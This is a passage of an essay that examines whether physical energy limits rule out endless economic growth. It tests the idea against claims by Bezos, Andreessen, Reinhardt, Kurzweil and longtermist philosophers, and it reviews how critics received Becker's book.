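Even if substitution turns out to be easy, so that physical goods don't hold the economy back, the output of other goods would still have to keep growing on the same amount of energy.

Nearly everything people value uses at least a little energy, and steady growth would eventually use up even huge efficiency gains, just as it would use up energy supplies. If value per joule across the whole economy now rose a trillionfold, as Bezos says the efficiency of computers has, that would sustain annual growth of 2.3 percent for another 1,200 years. Ordinary computing also has a known efficiency limit, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Humanity's 20 terawatts could therefore power at most about 7 × 10³³ erasures a second.

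In *Can Exponential Economic Growth Continue Forever?*, the techno-optimist blogger ivy0 reaches a similar point from the second law of thermodynamics. ivy0 calculates that at 2 percent annual growth, people would use up all the order available to them in the solar system in about 4,000 years, and in the Milky Way in about 7,000. After that, the economy could keep growing exponentially only if it decoupled from entropy, which ivy0 doesn't rule out.

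The usual reply is that value comes from ideas, and ideas won't run out. Naudé quotes the economist Paul Romer's example of recipes made from the hundred or so chemical elements. With ten elements per recipe, there are more possible recipes than seconds since the Big Bang. But exponential growth reaches large numbers quickly. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to include or leave out each of 100 elements, and a stock of recipes that started at one and grew by 2 percent a year would include them all in 3,500 years.

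But real recipes also specify amounts, temperatures and the order of steps. Each added yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possibilities, which allows another 35 years of growth. There are enough possible designs that take a million such choices to describe for 35 million years of growth. The number of possible ideas therefore does little to limit growth.

Limited energy may constrain the search for good ideas. In the semi-endogenous theory of growth, which Naudé discusses, new ideas come from researchers, and each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. Steady exponential growth therefore needs an ever-growing research effort. If fixed energy eventually capped the number of researchers, human or machine, living standards could keep rising forever, but their percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

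Growth might also end because people stop wanting more. Smith, who defended economists against Murphy, thinks it probably will, perhaps because people learn to change their own desires until they are content with the world they have. Murphy's test is whether people living 400 years apart would always agree on which of their lives was better.

If the economy grew 2 percent a year for 1,000 years and the population held steady, real income per person would reach about 400 million times today's. It is hard to imagine anyone being 400 million times better off, but real GDP could grow that much without that happening. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by comparing neighbouring years at the prices of the time, so a long series of small improvements could compound to that total. Whether people would keep paying for such improvements for a thousand years depends on what they want. Murphy acknowledged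 in 2011 that this part of his case was "a stretch outside my usual comfort zone".

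## Does the argument refute techno-optimists and longtermists?

The end of growth is a problem only for people whose plans require endless growth. Bezos, Andreessen and Reinhardt all call for that, at least if taken literally. Kurzweil and the longtermist philosophers expect a future that is enormous but finite, and some of them had argued before Becker that today's growth can't last.

### Bezos's trillion people

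Energy limits don't rule out Bezos's trillion people. At today's world average of about 2.4 kilowatts each, they would use 2,400 TW, which is about 120 times what humanity uses now but only about six trillionths of the Sun's output. Becker has other objections to living in space, including the harsh conditions on Mars, which he writes "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti".

At 2.3 percent growth, energy use would reach 2,400 TW in about 210 years, with each person using no more than today. If Bezos then wanted energy use to keep rising at that rate, it would match the Sun's total output about 1,130 years later.

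Becker's argument undercuts Bezos's reason for leaving Earth, which is that energy use per person could then keep rising indefinitely. But Bezos could fairly reply that space would allow roughly a thousand more years of growth than Earth would, and that those extra years are worth having.

The space industry that Bezos and Elon Musk now propose is tiny on this scale. At Italian Tech Week in October 2025, Bezos predicted gigawatt data centres in orbit within 10 to 20 years. A gigawatt is one twenty-thousandth of humanity's present power use. When Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, he argued that in the long term AI could keep expanding only in space. Whether orbiting data centres make sense depends on things like launch costs and cooling, not on limits that are centuries away.

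### Andreessen and Reinhardt

Techno-optimists think technology and growth will solve most human problems and that we should speed them up. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". He wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". If growth has to end and he is right that societies must grow to survive, every society will eventually die.

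But Andreessen also accepts that the use of natural resources has "sharp limits, both real and political". He concludes that technology is "the only perpetual source of growth", because it lets people make more with less. On that view, the economy can keep growing after energy use stops growing, so his position depends on the economists being right about decoupling. He goes further than most of them when he quotes the designer Buckminster Fuller's prediction that people will eventually "do everything with nothing".

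"Infinity" may only be rhetoric, but Andreessen's finite target would also overheat the Earth. He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. At Bezos's figure of 11,000 watts per person, today's population would use about 90,000 TW, roughly half of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Andreessen wants to rely on nuclear fission and fusion, so nearly all of this would be new heat. Murphy's temperature equation gives an average surface temperature of about 53 °C. With the 50 billion people Andreessen thinks could "quite easily" live here, it gives about 150 °C. His target would be possible only if most of the energy were used away from Earth.

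Reinhardt makes a similar case for more energy in Works in Progress' *Making energy too cheap to meter*. He says energy use per person grew by about 2 percent a year for hundreds of years after the steam engine was invented, until the trend broke in the 1970s, and he wants to restore that growth. He argues that a sustainable world would limit what people can physically do, while a world that welcomed energy use would have "no upper bound".

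Physics limits energy use in either world. If population stayed constant and energy use per person grew by 2 percent a year, in about 460 years humanity would need all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Reinhardt is choosing a higher limit over a lower one, which can still be sensible, and much of what he wants doesn't depend on endless growth. By his figures, giving everyone the average American's energy use would take about a fourfold increase. Even the future he imagines, in which anyone can travel anywhere within two hours, needs a large energy supply but not an endlessly growing one.

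He also says that more energy and greater efficiency are economically "indistinguishable" as progress. This weakens his claim that capping energy use would leave people fighting over "a fixed pie", because greater efficiency could still make the pie bigger.

### Kurzweil's finite Singularity

Kurzweil doesn't predict infinite growth, though the term "singularity" makes him look like an easy target for Becker's argument. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the chapter of Becker's book about Kurzweil, explains the name this way. But in his *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil puts the universe's capacity for intelligence at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second and calls such levels "decidedly finite". The only way he offers past this limit is colonising other universes, which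 he admits is speculative.

Kurzweil had already discussed the second law of thermodynamics in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). He said the growth of intelligence might "saturate at some point", though far beyond anything people can now conceive. He treated disorder as a resource for evolution, so growth would have more of what it needs as entropy rises. But rising entropy also leaves less energy able to do work.

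Kurzweil's timetable is easier to challenge than the endpoint he predicts. In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil (2002) says intelligence will overrule physical forces by manipulating the laws of nature, "not by literally repealing" them. He also projects that computing capacity will grow by a factor of 10⁹⁰ within 300 years, enough to exceed an estimate of all the information the universe can hold. But nothing leaving Earth could travel more than 300 light years in that time. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere of that radius contains about 400,000 of the roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil suggests that wormholes might provide shortcuts, but nobody has found one.

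An energy limit also affects Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045. He estimates that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a billion times that is 10³⁵. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, with the least energy physics allows at room temperature, ordinary computers would need about 290 TW. Humanity's entire energy use would have to grow by about 15 percent a year until 2045 to reach that level, and real chips use far more than the minimum. Kurzweil could answer that future computers might avoid erasing bits, or that better software could raise intelligence with less calculation. The limit makes his date harder to believe but doesn't refute it.

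Becker's chapter has a better objection to Kurzweil, which concerns his evidence. Kurzweil plots milestones in evolution and technology to show that they are arriving faster and faster. Becker says the graph shows "a linear countdown to the present moment on a logarithmic scale". The straight line means that the gaps between milestones are proportional to how long ago they happened. A list of milestones could easily have this pattern because people remember recent events in more detail, and the gaps would appear to shrink to nothing at whatever date someone drew the graph.

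### Longtermists need many lives, not endless growth

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live then. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill bases the case for it on three claims: future people matter morally, there may be a great many of them, and people today can make those future lives better. None of these claims requires growth to continue forever.

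In one of MacAskill's examples, humanity stays on Earth at its present population for 500 million years, which gives a million future people for every person alive today. If energy use stayed at 20 TW for all that time, the total would equal what the Sun emits in about 14 minutes.

Some longtermist visions are much larger. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book, describes 10⁴⁵ digital people living in computer simulations across the Milky Way. Over 10 billion years, 100 billion stars like the Sun would emit about 1.2 × 10⁵⁵ joules. Divided among 10⁴⁵ lives, that is 12 billion joules each, enough to run a human brain at 20 watts for about 19 years. Digital minds would need to be only about four times as energy-efficient as brains for each to live 80 years. A limit on energy therefore doesn't rule out this vision, though it may be impossible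 to build such minds, and they might not be conscious.

The same review accuses MacAskill of wanting "endless economic growth". But MacAskill writes in his first chapter that 2 percent growth for 10,000 years "just doesn't seem possible", because it would make the economy 10⁸⁶ times larger, and there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth.

The reviewers have a better case when they say that he wants much more growth now. He treats long-term stagnation as a serious danger, and The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* explains that longtermists fear a slowdown could delay or prevent the vast future they hope for. Growth is therefore a means of reaching that future, and it can stop afterward.

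### Karnofsky's atoms

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of MacAskill's calculation, which Vinding quotes. Hanson calculated that if the economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), adapted the argument in *This Can't Go On* (2021). He calculated that another 8,200 years of 2 percent annual growth would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy.

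Some readers replied, as economists had to Murphy, that value can keep rising without more material. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, answers with a thought experiment in which the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world economy now produces in a year. It has one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year made up entirely of such seconds. At 2 percent growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better.

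Karnofsky says his argument isn't a proof. He asks why anyone should expect a trend only a couple of hundred years old to last another 10,000. His argument connects physical limits to the economy better than anything in Becker's interviews, a step Becker leaves largely undefended. But Karnofsky assumes that 2 percent growth means 2 percent more of whatever people value. Measured GDP needn't work that way, so his argument is stronger against endless growth in value than against endless growth in measured GDP.

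Toby Ord, another of the longtermist philosophers Becker criticises, was more cautious when he replied to Hanson in 2009. He said physics probably allows only finitely many distinguishable states in any region of space, but that we can't infer from this how much value the region could hold. He also thought some arrangements of matter might have infinite value. In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), David Manheim and Anders Sandberg, a researcher Becker interviewed for the book, argue that both economic growth and value are finite unless current physics is badly wrong. 80,000 Hours describes Sandberg's planned book, *Grand Futures*, as being about what living things might accomplish "given the laws of physics".

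MacAskill and Karnofsky use the end of growth to support their own views. If growth as fast as today's can last only a few thousand years in a history that might last millions, people now live in a very unusual period. MacAskill thinks this gives them unusual power to influence the future.

Becker therefore needs other arguments to refute longtermism, and his book has several. He rejects the idea that creating more happy people makes the world better. He also argues that tiny changes in guessed probabilities can reverse longtermist conclusions, and that nobody has good grounds for expecting the risk of extinction to stay near zero for billions of years. If he is right about extinction risk, the expected number of future lives could be enormously lower, even if there were energy for all of them.

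### Growth driven by AI

Some of Becker's targets expect AI to speed growth up. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965: a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could design better ones still. If energy use grew faster as a result, it would reach the same limits sooner. Starting from 18 TW, the dates would be:

| Annual growth in energy use | All sunlight striking the Earth | The Sun's whole output | All stars within reach at light speed |
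| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 310 years | 1,040 years | 1,600 years |
| 30% | 35 years | 117 years | 160 years |
| 100% | 13 years | 44 years | 56 years |

The last column uses the same rough assumptions as the earlier estimate for expansion at the speed of light. The economy could grow faster than energy use for a while, so these aren't strict limits on economic growth.

A growth explosion would therefore have to be short, but nothing in the table suggests that one couldn't start. The Sun's output is about 20 trillion times humanity's present power use, enough for 44 doublings. People who fear or hope for an explosion usually care about the first few doublings, since even ten would transform the world.

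Vinding gives separate reasons for doubt in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, pointing out that economists generally forecast slower growth and that many technologies can't become orders of magnitude more efficient. The forecasts are weak evidence here because the economists mostly assume that nothing like Good's machine will exist. According to a review by the technology writer Wendy M. Grossman, Becker concludes that human-level AI is at best a long way off, partly because people understand so little about how the brain works. The limits on energy don't support that conclusion, which is about how hard AI is to build.

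### Fear of stagnation

Becker has a better answer to people who accept that growth must end but think the end is too far away to matter. Fear of stagnation and the promise of space can both become excuses for neglecting the limits people face now. In a friendly review, Making New Worlds argues that space advocates use their horror of sustainability to sell space settlements, which then seem to excuse everyone from living sustainably on Earth. The reviewer finds this ironic, because people living in space would depend on recycling and closed ecosystems more than anyone else.

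This charge fits Bezos and Reinhardt well, since they present sustainability as rationing or scarcity. It would be stronger with evidence that the promise of space makes people do less about the climate. Reinhardt, for one, wants cheap energy partly so that people can remove carbon dioxide from the air.

The charge fits MacAskill less well. He calls innovation in clean energy a "baseline longtermist activity" and says that its health benefits alone would justify it. Becker complains that MacAskill and Ord underestimate the danger from climate change. He adds that once they classify a threat as existential, they let no lesser harm to people alive today outweigh it. Both criticisms would matter just as much even if energy use could grow forever.

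### How reviewers responded

Friendly reviewers have mostly accepted the growth argument without examining the step from limits on energy growth to limits on economic growth. Grossman agrees that exponential trends end and calls Becker's debunking "essential". Dave Karpf, in *Book Review*, praises the book's "nice mix of science-dunks and social commentary". A reviewer with a more mixed opinion, quoted by the website Book Marks, thinks Becker is sharpest on longtermism and calls his prose "snappy if at times predictable".

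Critics sympathetic to effective altruism dispute Becker's ethics and his estimates of risk, but they don't defend endless growth. They say he attacks a crude utilitarianism that few effective altruists hold, and that he relies on hand-picked experts to claim that Ord and MacAskill disagree with mainstream climate science. They also complain that he says little about the movement's donations to fight poverty and malaria. Their silence about growth proves little by itself, but years before Becker's book, Karnofsky and MacAskill had both argued in print that growth can't continue at today's pace.
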